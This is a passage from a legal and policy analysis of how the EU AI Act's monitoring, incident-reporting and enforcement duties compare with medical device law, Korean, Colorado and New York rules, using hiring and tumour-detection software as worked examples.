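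These standards have missed their deadlines, so speed is a poor argument for them. A committee can probably still revise a standard faster than lawmakers can amend a regulation, which will matter as AI changes. But CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up the work partly by letting drafts skip the formal vote, which removes one opportunity to object.

Making standards voluntary protects companies more than the people their systems assess. A large developer can reject a standard and pay lawyers to defend another method, while a developer with ten staff will usually follow the standard because it cannot afford the legal costs. An applicant rejected by the system has no say in that choice, and the presumption that a system meeting the standard complies with the law may make it harder for an authority to act on the applicant's complaint.

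Public bodies have some control over the standards. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers without a vote, and the Commission can decline to cite a standard. Member states and the European Parliament can object after it is cited. These powers work best against a standard that plainly contradicts the Act. They are less useful when a standard is compatible with the Act but leaves a difficult choice to companies, because there may be no specific clause to reject.

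On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She cannot force it to comply. Publishing the minutes and the names of the experts' employers would, though it left the balance of interests on the committee unchanged, show which groups supported a disputed clause. It would also be much easier than replacing industry's expertise.

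### Whether a standard can define "acceptable"

The draft risk management standard lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, as long as its criteria are objective. More transparency would not settle what that level should be. Standards for electrical medical equipment, by contrast, limit the current that may leak into a patient, because engineers can measure it and doctors know roughly how much is dangerous. There is no comparable measurement for deciding how many older applicants a hiring program should be allowed to wrongly reject. A committee that chose a number would be making a political decision, and one number could not suit both hiring software and tumour scanners.

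The Commission's checklist makes standards harder to write because they should leave "no room for arbitrary choices" but also avoid interpreting legal requirements. If the risk standard set a four-point gap between age groups as acceptable, it would come close to interpreting discrimination law, but without a limit, each developer chooses its own. The drafters therefore regulate how the company makes the choice, which is defensible as long as the procedure is demanding.

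A demanding procedure could require the developer to set its criteria before it sees the results, justify them, and consult the people at risk. The draft of EN 18286 has an annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights, but the annex is only informative, so a developer could follow the standard without asking any older applicants or their representatives what they would consider acceptable.

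Suppose two developers follow the current risk standard. One accepts an unjustified gap of one percentage point in shortlisting rates and the other accepts four. If each program handles 4,000 applications a month from the disadvantaged group, the first developer tolerates 40 lost shortlist places a month and the second 160. Both have written, measurable criteria, so if the Commission cites the standard unchanged, both will claim the presumption of conformity with Article 9.

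An authority would have a good answer to the second developer, because the presumption extends only to what a standard covers. This standard expressly does not specify acceptable levels of risk, so the presumption would protect the developer's method but not the four points. The developer could reply that it followed the recognised method for judging risk, and that Article 9 requires only that the risk "is judged to be acceptable". The Commission could prevent this argument by stating, when it cites the standard, that the presumption does not extend to the level of risk a company chooses.

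## How medical device law and other AI laws define the same duties

EU medical device law is far more specific than the AI Act about how a company must monitor its product, though it also sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. The Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021, so makers of AI devices already have to follow its monitoring rules, while Article 72 of the AI Act most likely doesn't bind anyone yet.

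### The surveillance plan for medical devices

Suppose a company sells software that marks suspected tumours on scans. Article 83 requires it to run a surveillance system suited to the device and its risk class, and Article 84 requires a written plan. Annex III of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) specifies what the plan must contain. The company has to collect and use:

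- information on serious incidents and on corrective action in the field;
- records of less serious incidents and undesirable side-effects;
- information from trend reporting;
- technical literature, databases and registers;
- complaints and other feedback from users, distributors and importers;
- public information about similar devices.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires only "relevant" data. A tumour-software company would breach the device rules if it never looked at a rival's published error rates, but the developer of a CV-ranking program could ignore its rivals' error rates without breaching Article 72.

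The plan must also describe how the company will assess the data, investigate complaints, start corrective measures and trace the affected devices. It must contain "suitable indicators and threshold values", according to a summary of the EU list by the TGA, Australia's medical devices regulator. The company must use these values when it reassesses the device's risks and benefits, so the annex links monitoring to risk management, which Article 72 does not do.

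The annex does not set the values, so the company may decide to react when the share of missed tumours rises from 5% to 6%, or only when it reaches 10%. But it must choose before it sees the results. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally falls into class IIa or higher, for which an outside assessor, called a notified body, checks documentation before issuing a certificate. If the notified body thought 10% was too lax, it could object before any hospital bought the software. By contrast, the developer of a CV-ranking program can wait until a gap appears and then decide whether it matters.

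### Periodic reports and trends

The device rules also require manufacturers to draw conclusions from their data and report them. Article 85 requires a report for devices in the lowest class, which the manufacturer updates when necessary. Article 86 requires a periodic safety update report for higher classes, at least every two years for class IIa and at least every year for classes IIb and III. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2022) explains that the periodic report was introduced to make the review of surveillance data more consistent and systematic.

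According to slides from the certification company BSI, each report must include sales figures, an estimate of the population using the device and, where practicable, how often people use it. Usage figures help readers interpret error counts, because fifty missed tumours would be alarming in 1,000 scans but might be a very good result in 100,000. Article 72 requires neither periodic reports nor usage figures.

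Article 88 adds a duty to report trends. A manufacturer must tell the authorities about a statistically significant increase in non-serious incidents or expected side-effects if the increase could significantly affect the benefit-risk balance and create an unacceptable risk. The post-market surveillance plan must specify the statistical method and the observation period. Under a European Commission expert-group document on trend reporting, the increase is measured against what the manufacturer specified in its technical documentation and product information.

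Suppose the tumour software's documentation gives an expected rate of 20 false alarms per 1,000 scans, and hospitals run 10,000 scans a month. The company should then expect about 200 false alarms a month. The total would exceed 227 by chance in only about one month out of forty, so 250 is a statistically significant increase. The company may then have to report it even though no patient has come to serious harm. A hospital that runs 200 scans a month expects four false alarms, so five would not seem unusual.

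A similar rule for hiring software would have made it much clearer when a developer must report bias, because the developer would report the statistical change and leave the legal question for later.

The device rule counts "incidents", which lets a manufacturer argue that a false alarm is not an incident if the documentation predicted some false alarms. The better reading is that a rise above the predicted rate is a deterioration in performance, which the regulation's definition of an incident covers.

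### Changes the FDA approves in advance

The United States relies less on plans and more on reports of individual events. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order surveillance studies of particular products, but the main duty for all manufacturers is to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. They normally have 30 days to report, or five if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

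American medical device law requires manufacturers to report a malfunction, even one that harmed nobody, if a repeat would probably kill or seriously injure someone. For example, if heart-monitoring software fails to send an alarm and a nurse notices the patient in time, the manufacturer must still report the failure. Article 73 of the AI Act does not cover such near misses.

The FDA is more inventive about updates. A manufacturer ordinarily needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which would make frequent retraining impractical. In December 2022, Congress allowed the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI software, which it finalised in December 2024, the plan has three parts:

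1. **The planned changes.** The tumour-software company might plan to retrain its model every quarter so that it can read images from two more types of scanner.
2. **The protocol for making them.** This covers the data, the retraining method, the tests, the pass marks and the way the company will release the update and inform users.
3. **The impact assessment.** The company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

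If the pass mark is finding 90% of tumours in a fixed set of test scans, the company does not have to ask the FDA again before releasing an update that finds 92%, but it may not use the plan to release one that finds 89%. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use, so the company could not use the plan to turn the software into a tool for diagnosing strokes.

The EU AI Act and US medical device law both exempt planned changes from a new assessment. Under the AI Act, the developer of a CV-ranking program approves its own plan. The FDA reviews a device manufacturer's plan before the changes are made and can object if, for example, the test set has too few scans from women. Congress also let the agency require performance standards for the changes and a notice if the device does not function as intended under the plan.

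A change control plan is voluntary and covers only changes that the manufacturer makes. If a hospital starts treating older patients and the unchanged software misses more of their tumours, the plan would not reveal this. The FDA does not normally check each planned update before release, so if it approves a poor test in the plan, poor updates could pass that test for years.

### What reports about AI devices reveal

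*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic assessment of how the FDA monitors AI devices on the market. It links 823 devices to 943 reports the agency received between 2010 and 2023. Manufacturers classified 857 of the reported events as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths.

Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microorganisms (319 reports) and a blood glucose monitor sold directly to consumers (275), account for 594 of the 943 reports, or 63%. According to the paper's text, more than 98% of the reports involve fewer than five devices, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The paper's own table does not support the 98% figure, because the four product codes with the most reports account for only 776 reports, or 82%.

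The concentration does not show that these two products are unsafe, because they may be more widely used than the others or their manufacturers may report more diligently. The database has no usage figures to settle the question, and the event types do not settle it either. In both cases classified as deaths, the relatives did not attribute the death to the glucose monitor. Some of the monitor's "malfunctions" were users' mistakes, such as testing with expired strips. A false negative from a heart scan, which the manufacturer reported as an injury, was a human analyst's error.

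Many reports also lacked basic facts, and reports about AI devices lacked them more often than reports about devices in general.

| Missing from the report | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The paper's counts for the second row give 65% rather than 73%, which is still far above 43%. Some manufacturers tried to fill the gaps but failed. The maker of the glucose monitor recorded that one customer refused to help investigate a fault.

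These figures show that detailed forms are of little use if people leave the fields blank. But better forms would not have solved the larger problem that Babic and colleagues identified, which is that many AI faults are invisible in a single case. Suppose a program gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 have it. For any one healthy patient, the estimate could still have been reasonable, since 80% allows for some healthy people. Each report covers a single case, so it can't show that the program is badly calibrated, which is visible only in the results for the whole group.

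*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found reported adverse events for 5.2% of the AI-enabled devices that the FDA cleared up to July 2023 and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than the rates for comparable devices without AI. These low rates could mean that the devices are safe or that users do not notice their errors. More devices had recalls than reported events, so at least some were recalled without a reported event, and their faults must have been found in another way.

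The codes for sorting reports of device problems are coarse. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), which used reports published up to August 2024, sorted device problems into 27 top-level categories. Only one covers software, so a model that has become less accurate for older patients falls into the same top-level category as a program that crashes.

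Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report every quarter on significant changes to their training data and to the conditions in which people use the device, and compare the results for similar patients. They recognise that "substantial" changes would be hard to define and that a manufacturer may not know its patients have changed. They also consider a label, like those on food, showing which groups the manufacturer tested the device on. A hospital in California could learn from the label that a program was tested only on white men in New York, but not that its performance had declined after the sale.

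None of this tests the European approach directly. On paper, the EU's trend reports and usage figures address two of the weaknesses in the American data, but the periodic reports are largely confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check whether manufacturers comply. For the AI Act, the American evidence suggests that the Commission should put more effort into the template for monitoring plans than into the form for serious incidents, because even a perfect incident form would miss a bias that appears only across thousands of applicants.

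### Whether the AI Act should apply to medical devices

From August 2028, makers of high-risk AI devices will have to comply with both device law and the AI Act. According to the industry association MedTech Europe, the Commission wanted the AI Act to keep applying directly during the Omnibus negotiations, with sector laws shaping how companies carry it out, while the Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into the sector laws entirely. The Council wanted parallel requirements, and its position prevailed.

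The adopted text adds Article 2(13) to the AI Act, under which the Commission must specify where sector rules that protect people at least as well can replace duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. For the tumour software, quality management is a strong candidate for replacement because device law already regulates it in detail. Device law has no close counterpart to the event logging duty in Article 12, so that duty is a weak candidate.

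The Commission cannot displace Articles 72 and 73, which cover post-market monitoring and incident reporting. It therefore cannot use this power where the case for it is strongest, since device law is clearly more detailed than the AI Act on monitoring. The practical effect is limited because device makers may combine the two monitoring plans and, under Article 73, need to report only breaches of fundamental rights obligations.

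A larger change may come from the revision of the device rules that the European Commission proposed in December 2025, which is not yet law. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* explains that the proposal would move medical devices to the group of products to which only a few of the AI Act's articles apply. Taylor Wessing (2026) expected the revision to become the main forum for resolving the overlap. The European Parliament's health committee has approved its own version, which keeps most of the Commission's text with some additions, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

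The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME) opposes the move. In March, CPME (2026) argued that the AI Act already lets device makers avoid duplication, that the Commission has published guidance on how the laws apply together, and that companies need stable legislation. Manufacturers reply that two sets of rules for one product raise costs and delay patients' access.

The manufacturers have the better argument on monitoring, since a company that follows Annex III of the device rules already does most of what Article 72 could require. The doctors' argument is stronger on the other duties. If devices moved from the AI Act to device law, the requirements on logging and human oversight would bind manufacturers only once they were written into device law, and the duty to report breaches of fundamental rights might disappear. The same proposal would also make device law less demanding about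 monitoring, since manufacturers would have to update their periodic safety reports less often, according to the software vendor Scilife.

### Machinery moves to its own law

Lawmakers have already done this for machinery. A company that sells a warehouse robot with an AI safety system that stops it when a person comes near will not have to follow Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act directly. Instead, the European Union's Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to amend Annex III of the Machinery Regulation to reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73, which cover quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reporting. These amendments must apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk rules start for AI in other regulated products.

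The word "reflected" leaves the Commission considerable freedom. It could copy the 15-day limit for reporting most serious incidents or choose another, and add the thresholds that Article 72 lacks. These duties also fit awkwardly in the annex, which contains health and safety requirements for the machine itself, such as guards and emergency stops, whereas a company must monitor and report for years after the sale. The Commission may add only "health and safety requirements", so it is doubtful whether a manufacturer would have to report a breach of fundamental rights that injured nobody.

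The list omits Article 20, on corrective action, but the Machinery Regulation has its own rules on correcting and recalling unsafe products. A bigger risk is that the amendments come too late. The Parliament and the Council have two months to object to them, and either can extend that by another two, so the Commission needs to adopt them by about the start of April 2028 to be safe. If the amendments are late, the robot's maker will have neither the AI Act's monitoring duty nor an equivalent in machinery law.

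### South Korea and Colorado

Two laws outside the EU cover hiring software and give its developer much less to do after the sale.

| The developer's duty | EU AI Act | South Korea | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor performance | Yes, with a written plan | Only as part of a risk management plan | No general duty |
| Inform customers | When the system does not comply | Not specified in the Act | When it makes a material update |
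| Report serious incidents to an authority | Yes, within 15 days at most | No general duty for hiring software | No |
| Keep records | Ten years for documents, at least six months for logs | Documents on safety measures | At least three years |

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It regulates "high-impact" AI, a category that includes systems for hiring, lending and medical devices. Under Article 34, a company that offers such a system must operate a risk management plan, protect users, ensure human supervision and keep records of its safety measures. As far as technically possible, it must also be able to explain the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the training data.

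The developer of a CV-ranking program would have to operate its risk management plan after release, but the Act does not specify any indicators, thresholds or frequency of review. If the program started to mark down older applicants, the developer would have to manage that risk only if its plan required checks that revealed it. Article 32 is stricter for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Their developers must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, maintain a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. These duties depend on the computing power used in training, so they may not apply to a small hiring model, regardless of how many applicants it rejects.

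The Korean government has also announced that it will not impose fines for at least the first year. After that, a company that neglects its risk management plan faces a fine only if it ignores an order to correct the problem, and the maximum is 30 million won (less than about €20,000).

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a narrower law before the original took effect. The 2024 act regulated "high-risk" systems and was due to take effect in February 2026, then in June. After a federal lawsuit, the state's attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*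 (2026).

Colorado's new law covers technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and insurance. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must give their customers documentation on intended uses, categories of training data, known limitations, and instructions for use and human review, and must notify them of material updates. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the documentation includes instructions for monitoring and that developers need only send update notices "within a reasonable time". Public release notes are enough if the developer also notifies each customer directly, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

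Suppose the program's shortlisting rate for older applicants falls because the applicants have changed. The developer has not updated the program, so it could argue that it has nothing to announce. The repealed law would have required it to disclose a known risk of discrimination to the attorney general and its customers within 90 days. Under the new law, the developer has no comparable duty and no obligation to look for the problem.

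Colorado's law is more precise than the EU's about record-keeping. Developers must keep version identifiers, changelogs and their update notices for at least three years. With these records, an investigator could at least find out which version of a system an employer was using when it rejected an applicant.

The new law also relies more on rejected applicants to find errors. Within 30 days of a rejection, the employer must describe the program's role in plain language, and the applicant can ask for corrections to inaccurate data and for a human review. The attorney general still has to write the detailed rules on these explanations by 1 January 2027, the day the duty starts. A review may help an applicant whose graduation year the program misread, but it is much less likely to uncover a four-point gap between age groups, because the reviewer will see only one CV and the developer does not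 have to compare the rest.

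## Enforcement, and how companies respond to vague duties

From December 2027, a market surveillance authority will be able to check whether the developer of a CV-ranking program monitors it, reports incidents and corrects faults. The authority will have wide powers to investigate the program and order changes. Its power to fine the developer for poor monitoring is less certain, because the AI Act's list of breaches that carry EU-level fines does not include Articles 72 and 73, which cover monitoring and incident reporting.

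### What an authority can inspect

Article 74 of the amended Act, in Osborne Clarke's copy, requires the provider to give the authority full access to its documentation and the system's training, validation and testing data, as far as the authority needs them. The authority can demand the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has exhausted tests based on the data and documentation, or found them insufficient. It can also request any logs that the provider controls.

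Inspectors can test a system without relying on the developer's records. EU market surveillance law lets them acquire a product under a cover identity, and Article 74 lets them do so remotely. An inspector could open an account as an employer, submit several hundred pairs of CVs that differ only in graduation year, and compare the scores. This test could reveal age bias within days, but not whether the developer's own monitoring would have found it.

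An equality body that suspects discrimination can obtain the provider's documents through the market surveillance authority. If the documents are not enough to determine whether discrimination occurred, it can ask the authority to organise a technical test. The Digital Omnibus routed these requests through the authority, although equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to approach companies directly.

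Anyone can complain to the authority under Article 85. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act sets no deadline for a reply, and a rejected applicant can rarely describe a pattern across cases. An engineer who knows that nobody reads the monitoring results would be a better source, and Article 87 extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

### Ordering a correction

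If an authority has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk, Article 79 requires it to evaluate whether the system complies with all the Act's requirements and obligations. If the system does not comply, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. The company must apply the correction throughout the EU.

A provider can restore an earlier version of a CV-ranking program within fifteen working days, but it may not be able to repair the monitoring in that time. If it receives data from only one employer, it could not gather enough in those fifteen days to prove that its correction had worked.

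If the company does not act, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country and must notify the Commission and the other member states, which then have three months to object. If any of them objects, the Commission decides within six months of the notification whether the measure was justified. The authority must state in the notification whether the breach is a banned practice, a failure to meet the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, a flaw in a standard, or a violation of the transparency rules in Article 50. Poor monitoring is not on this list, so an authority would be wise to connect it to Section 2, for example by showing that the provider never evaluated the risks that monitoring data would have revealed.

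Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. After consulting the bodies that protect fundamental rights, the authority must require the company to remove the risk. The Commission then reviews the measure. If a developer follows every harmonised standard but accepts an unjustified four-point gap between age groups, the authority could order it to close the gap without first proving that the developer's criteria for acceptable risk or monitoring plan breached the law.

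Article 82 partly makes up for the vague duties, but the authority still needs evidence of the risk. A developer that monitors poorly has little evidence to hand over, so the authority may have to collect data from employers or run its own tests. Article 82 also applies only once a risk exists, so it does not help an authority that wants a developer to improve its monitoring before anything goes wrong.

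### Fines for poor monitoring and missing reports

Under Article 99(4), a company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps, the limit is the lower of the two. Article 99(4) lists the duties these limits cover. For providers of high-risk systems, it refers mainly to Article 16, a list of duties that does not mention Article 72 or 73.

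An authority can still act on most monitoring failures through Article 16. It requires a quality management system that complies with Article 17, which covers the "setting-up, implementation and maintenance" of monitoring under Article 72. A provider that wrote a plan but never carried it out has therefore probably breached Article 17. A provider with no plan has also breached Article 11, because the plan is part of the technical documentation.

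The argument is weaker for incident reports, since Article 17 requires only "procedures related to the reporting of a serious incident". If a developer has sound procedures but a manager decides not to report a case of discrimination, the authority could argue that the quality management system failed to ensure compliance with the Act, but one failure does not prove that the system was defective. If that argument fails, the authority must rely on Article 99(1), which requires member states to set penalties for any other infringement, and those penalties may differ from country to country.

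| Provider's breach | Supervised by a national authority | Supervised by the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring plan | EU-level fine, through Articles 11 and 16 | EU-level fine |
| Plan exists but nobody carries it out | EU-level fine, through Articles 16 and 17 | EU-level fine |
| Known fault left uncorrected | EU-level fine, through Articles 16 and 20 | EU-level fine |
| One serious incident not reported despite sound procedures | Probably only a national penalty | EU-level fine |

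The right-hand column differs because the European Union's Digital Omnibus added Article 75c, which lets the AI Office impose fines at the Article 99(4) level for breaches of any applicable provision, "including those not listed" there. A large AI company that sells a hiring tool built on its own model could therefore face a fine of 3% of turnover for failing to file a report, while a competitor using a rented model might face only a national penalty.

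An employer that conceals a serious incident is clearly liable to an EU-level fine, because the list in Article 99(4) covers the deployer's duties in Article 26, which include telling the provider and the authority about such incidents. This is odd because the developer has the main duty to report. When lawmakers extended the list in 2026, they added the Article 25 duties to help a new provider and to make written agreements with suppliers, but not Articles 72 and 73.

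A provider could also challenge the fine. EU law requires that people be able to foresee which conduct is punishable, and a provider could argue that it was never told how small a gap its monitoring had to detect. This defence would be weak for a provider that collected no data, but stronger for one that followed a written plan but collected too little. When setting the fine, the authority must consider, among other things, how many people the breach affected, whether it was intentional or negligent, what the provider saved by it, and whether the provider reported it.

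### The AI Office and the national authorities

The AI Office alone supervises AI systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), a short news summary. National authorities continue to supervise AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure, as well as certain systems for police, borders, banks and courts.

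The office can inspect premises, accept binding promises from a company, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover to enforce its decisions. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the penalty could be up to about €1.4 million a day. When the office finds a breach or makes a promise binding, it must publish the decision and name the company. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the office's supervision can ask the office to act, and the office must reply within four months.

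Employers that buy such a tool remain under national supervision, so two authorities may investigate the same age bias. The AI Office would examine the developer's monitoring, and a national authority would examine whether the employer ignored warnings. A national authority may also depend on the AI Office when a small firm builds a hiring tool on another company's model. If the authority cannot get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the office to obtain it. The office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

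The high-risk rules were postponed partly because national authorities were late, and it is hard to tell how many are ready now. The Future of Privacy Forum listed a handful of countries that had notified a single point of contact, but the list is only a rough guide. A country may notify a contact before its authority has inspectors, and some countries missing from the list may already have designated an authority.

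Article 70 requires national authorities to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection, fundamental rights and safety. Member states must report to the Commission on these resources every two years. The next reports are due by 2 August 2027, four months before the rules apply to hiring software. If the reports show a shortage, authorities will have little time to recruit people who can test a ranking model and also understand discrimination law.

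### Why uncertainty can lead to too little care or too much

How often authorities inspect also affects how companies interpret vague duties. Companies may exploit gaps in the rules, but economists have found that uncertainty can also make them overcautious. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, studied a company that must choose how much risk to impose on others before it knows how much a court will allow. Their example was a railway whose sparks can set fire to neighbouring fields. For a software developer, less monitoring would mean more risk to others.

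Let L be the harm the company can expect to cause, and F the chance that a court holds it liable. L′ and F′ are the increases in each when the company takes slightly more risk. At the level of risk that is best for society, the benefit to the company of slightly more risk exactly equals the extra harm, L′. But the company expects to pay only a share F of that extra harm. It also becomes slightly more likely to pay for all the harm, which costs it F′ × L. Its net gain from taking more risk is therefore:

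(1 − F) × L′ − F′ × L

If the result is positive, the company takes too little care, because it expects to avoid paying part of the cost. If it is negative, the company takes too much care, because a small extra precaution noticeably reduces its chance of having to pay a large sum.

The result depends on how the penalty is calculated. If a company that narrowly misses the standard pays only for the harm beyond what the law allowed, its penalty is close to zero, so the term F′ × L disappears and uncertainty leads only to too little care. If even a narrow miss can bring a large penalty, companies may overspend. For the same reason, the usual advice to raise penalties in proportion to how rarely offenders are caught can go too far. An authority would encourage excessive caution if it fined every inadequate monitoring plan near the maximum, and too little if it based fines only on the size of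 the shortfall.

The model assumes that companies maximise profit, are indifferent to risk and can estimate their chances. A developer with ten staff may be unable to make that estimate, and a cautious legal department may worry more about one large fine than its average cost suggests. Craswell and Calfee returned to the subject a year later in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), which economists generally credit with the result. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, agree that companies may respond to uncertainty by doing slightly more or slightly less. They add that the larger effect is a greater risk that the regulator will disapprove, which helps explain why large companies sometimes accept a less favourable rule if it is clear. *Probabilistic Compliance* is more definite about the direction, concluding that less uncertainty tends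 to make companies choose more compliant positions.

Precise rules take effort to write because someone has to work out what they should require. In 1992, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that this effort is worthwhile when the same question arises often. Lawmakers answer it once, whereas under a vague standard each company pays for advice and each court has to decide again. This favours a precise monitoring rule for common products such as hiring software, and a flexible standard for unusual systems, where a single numerical requirement might not suit any of them.

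### How inspections and fines change the cheapest choice

Suppose a developer can choose between three levels of monitoring. The more it spends, the less likely an inspector is to judge its monitoring inadequate, but no level rules that out because Article 72 sets no threshold. The developer's expected yearly cost is what it spends on monitoring, plus the fine multiplied by the chance of an inspection and by the chance that the inspector judges the monitoring inadequate.

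| Monitoring | Yearly spending | Chance of an adverse judgement if inspected | Expected cost: certain inspection, €3m fine | Expected cost: 10% chance of inspection, €3m fine | Expected cost: certain inspection, €15m fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | €0.1m | 60% | €1.9m | **€0.28m** | €9.1m |
| Moderate | €0.4m | 20% | **€1.0m** | €0.46m | €3.4m |
| Extensive | €1m | 5% | €1.15m | €1.02m | **€1.75m** |

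The cheapest choice in each case is in bold. Whether it is also the right amount of care depends on the harm to applicants. Suppose that harm amounts to €2 million a year with basic monitoring, €0.5 million with moderate monitoring and €0.4 million with extensive monitoring. Adding the developer's spending gives totals of €2.1 million, €0.9 million and €1.4 million, so moderate monitoring is best for society. With rare inspections, the developer does too little. When inspection is certain and the fine is €15 million, it chooses extensive monitoring, spending €0.6 million more than on moderate monitoring to prevent €0.1 million of harm.

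Suppose the Commission clarified that moderate monitoring is enough and basic monitoring is not. The developer would have no reason to pay for extensive monitoring, whatever the fine. Authorities could also inspect less often. With a €3 million fine, moderate monitoring becomes cheaper than basic monitoring once the chance of inspection exceeds 10%, compared with 25% under the vague duty. A clear threshold would therefore be most valuable where authorities have few inspectors.

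Company size also matters because it affects the maximum fine. This is €300,000 for a small developer with a turnover of €10 million, €3 million for a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, and €15 million for a larger company with a turnover of up to €500 million. If the small developer's monitoring costs were the same as in the table, basic monitoring would be its cheapest choice even if an inspector came every year (€0.28 million against €0.46 million). The developer would probably worry more about an order to withdraw its only product than about the fine.

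All these figures are invented, and they leave out the consequences of finding a fault. A spark arrester on a railway engine prevents fires, but monitoring can also reveal a fault that the company must then correct and perhaps report. It may also give rejected applicants evidence for a claim. A developer may therefore choose basic monitoring to avoid discovering faults.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

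Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have certain hiring software independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The audit compares selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age.

The law is more specific than Article 72 about what to measure, but it leaves employers to decide whether it applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same program can therefore have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process.

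For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search for the required documents from 391 employers, about five months after the law took effect. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Missing documents do not prove that an employer broke the law, because it may use no such tool, have decided that its tool is outside the law, still be waiting for an auditor, or have sent its notices by email. The paper therefore calls the missing documents "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer has complied.

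Nearly all the published audits reported a ratio above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule of thumb. This is weak evidence that the tools are fair, because an employer with a poor result could decide not to publish it. Employers also have a financial incentive to withhold poor results. By the study's calculation, the city's fines could reach at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more, and a published audit might help someone bring one. Gerchick et al. (2025) later found more audits, but still only 44, when they collected every public report they knew of by early November 2024.

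The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025 and called the system "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The auditors also called the city's 311 helpline to raise concerns about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. The 17 problems are not proven violations, and several could concern the same company. But the difference suggests that even published audits do little to protect applicants unless the regulator examines them carefully. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's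 recommendations.

Some problems lie in the audits themselves. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's worked example for apparently merging data from different jobs and even different employers, the same mistake as in the supermarket and law firm example.

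New York's experience fits the prediction that rare inspections lead to little effort, but does not prove it. There was no similar city with a clearer law or stricter enforcement to compare it with, and the 2024 study had no access to what employers did in private. The AI Act also avoids some of New York's mistakes. It explicitly lists recruitment software, prevents developers of tools that profile applicants from exempting themselves, and puts the main duties on the developer, which has better access to the model than an employer does. Its authorities can investigate without a complaint, a power the New York law did not give the city. However, monitoring plans under the AI Act are confidential, so students could not repeat the New York study in Europe, and a plan may never be read outside the company if no authority asks for it.

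Some New York employers may have been waiting for an auditor. Companies preparing for the AI Act can also wait, and the start-up that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied was inclined to do so with its technical documentation. This is a sensible response to uncertainty for a document that the company can rewrite. Waiting is riskier for monitoring, because a developer that has not arranged to receive data from its customers cannot recover figures that nobody collected.

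## Compensation for people harmed

Fines go to the state, and correcting a system helps only future patients or applicants, so neither compensates people already harmed. For that, the AI Act relies on other laws. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 170*, EU and national law "already provide effective remedies". This is much more accurate for a patient whose tumour a program missed than for an applicant whom a hiring program marked down because of age.

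### Complaints and explanations under the AI Act

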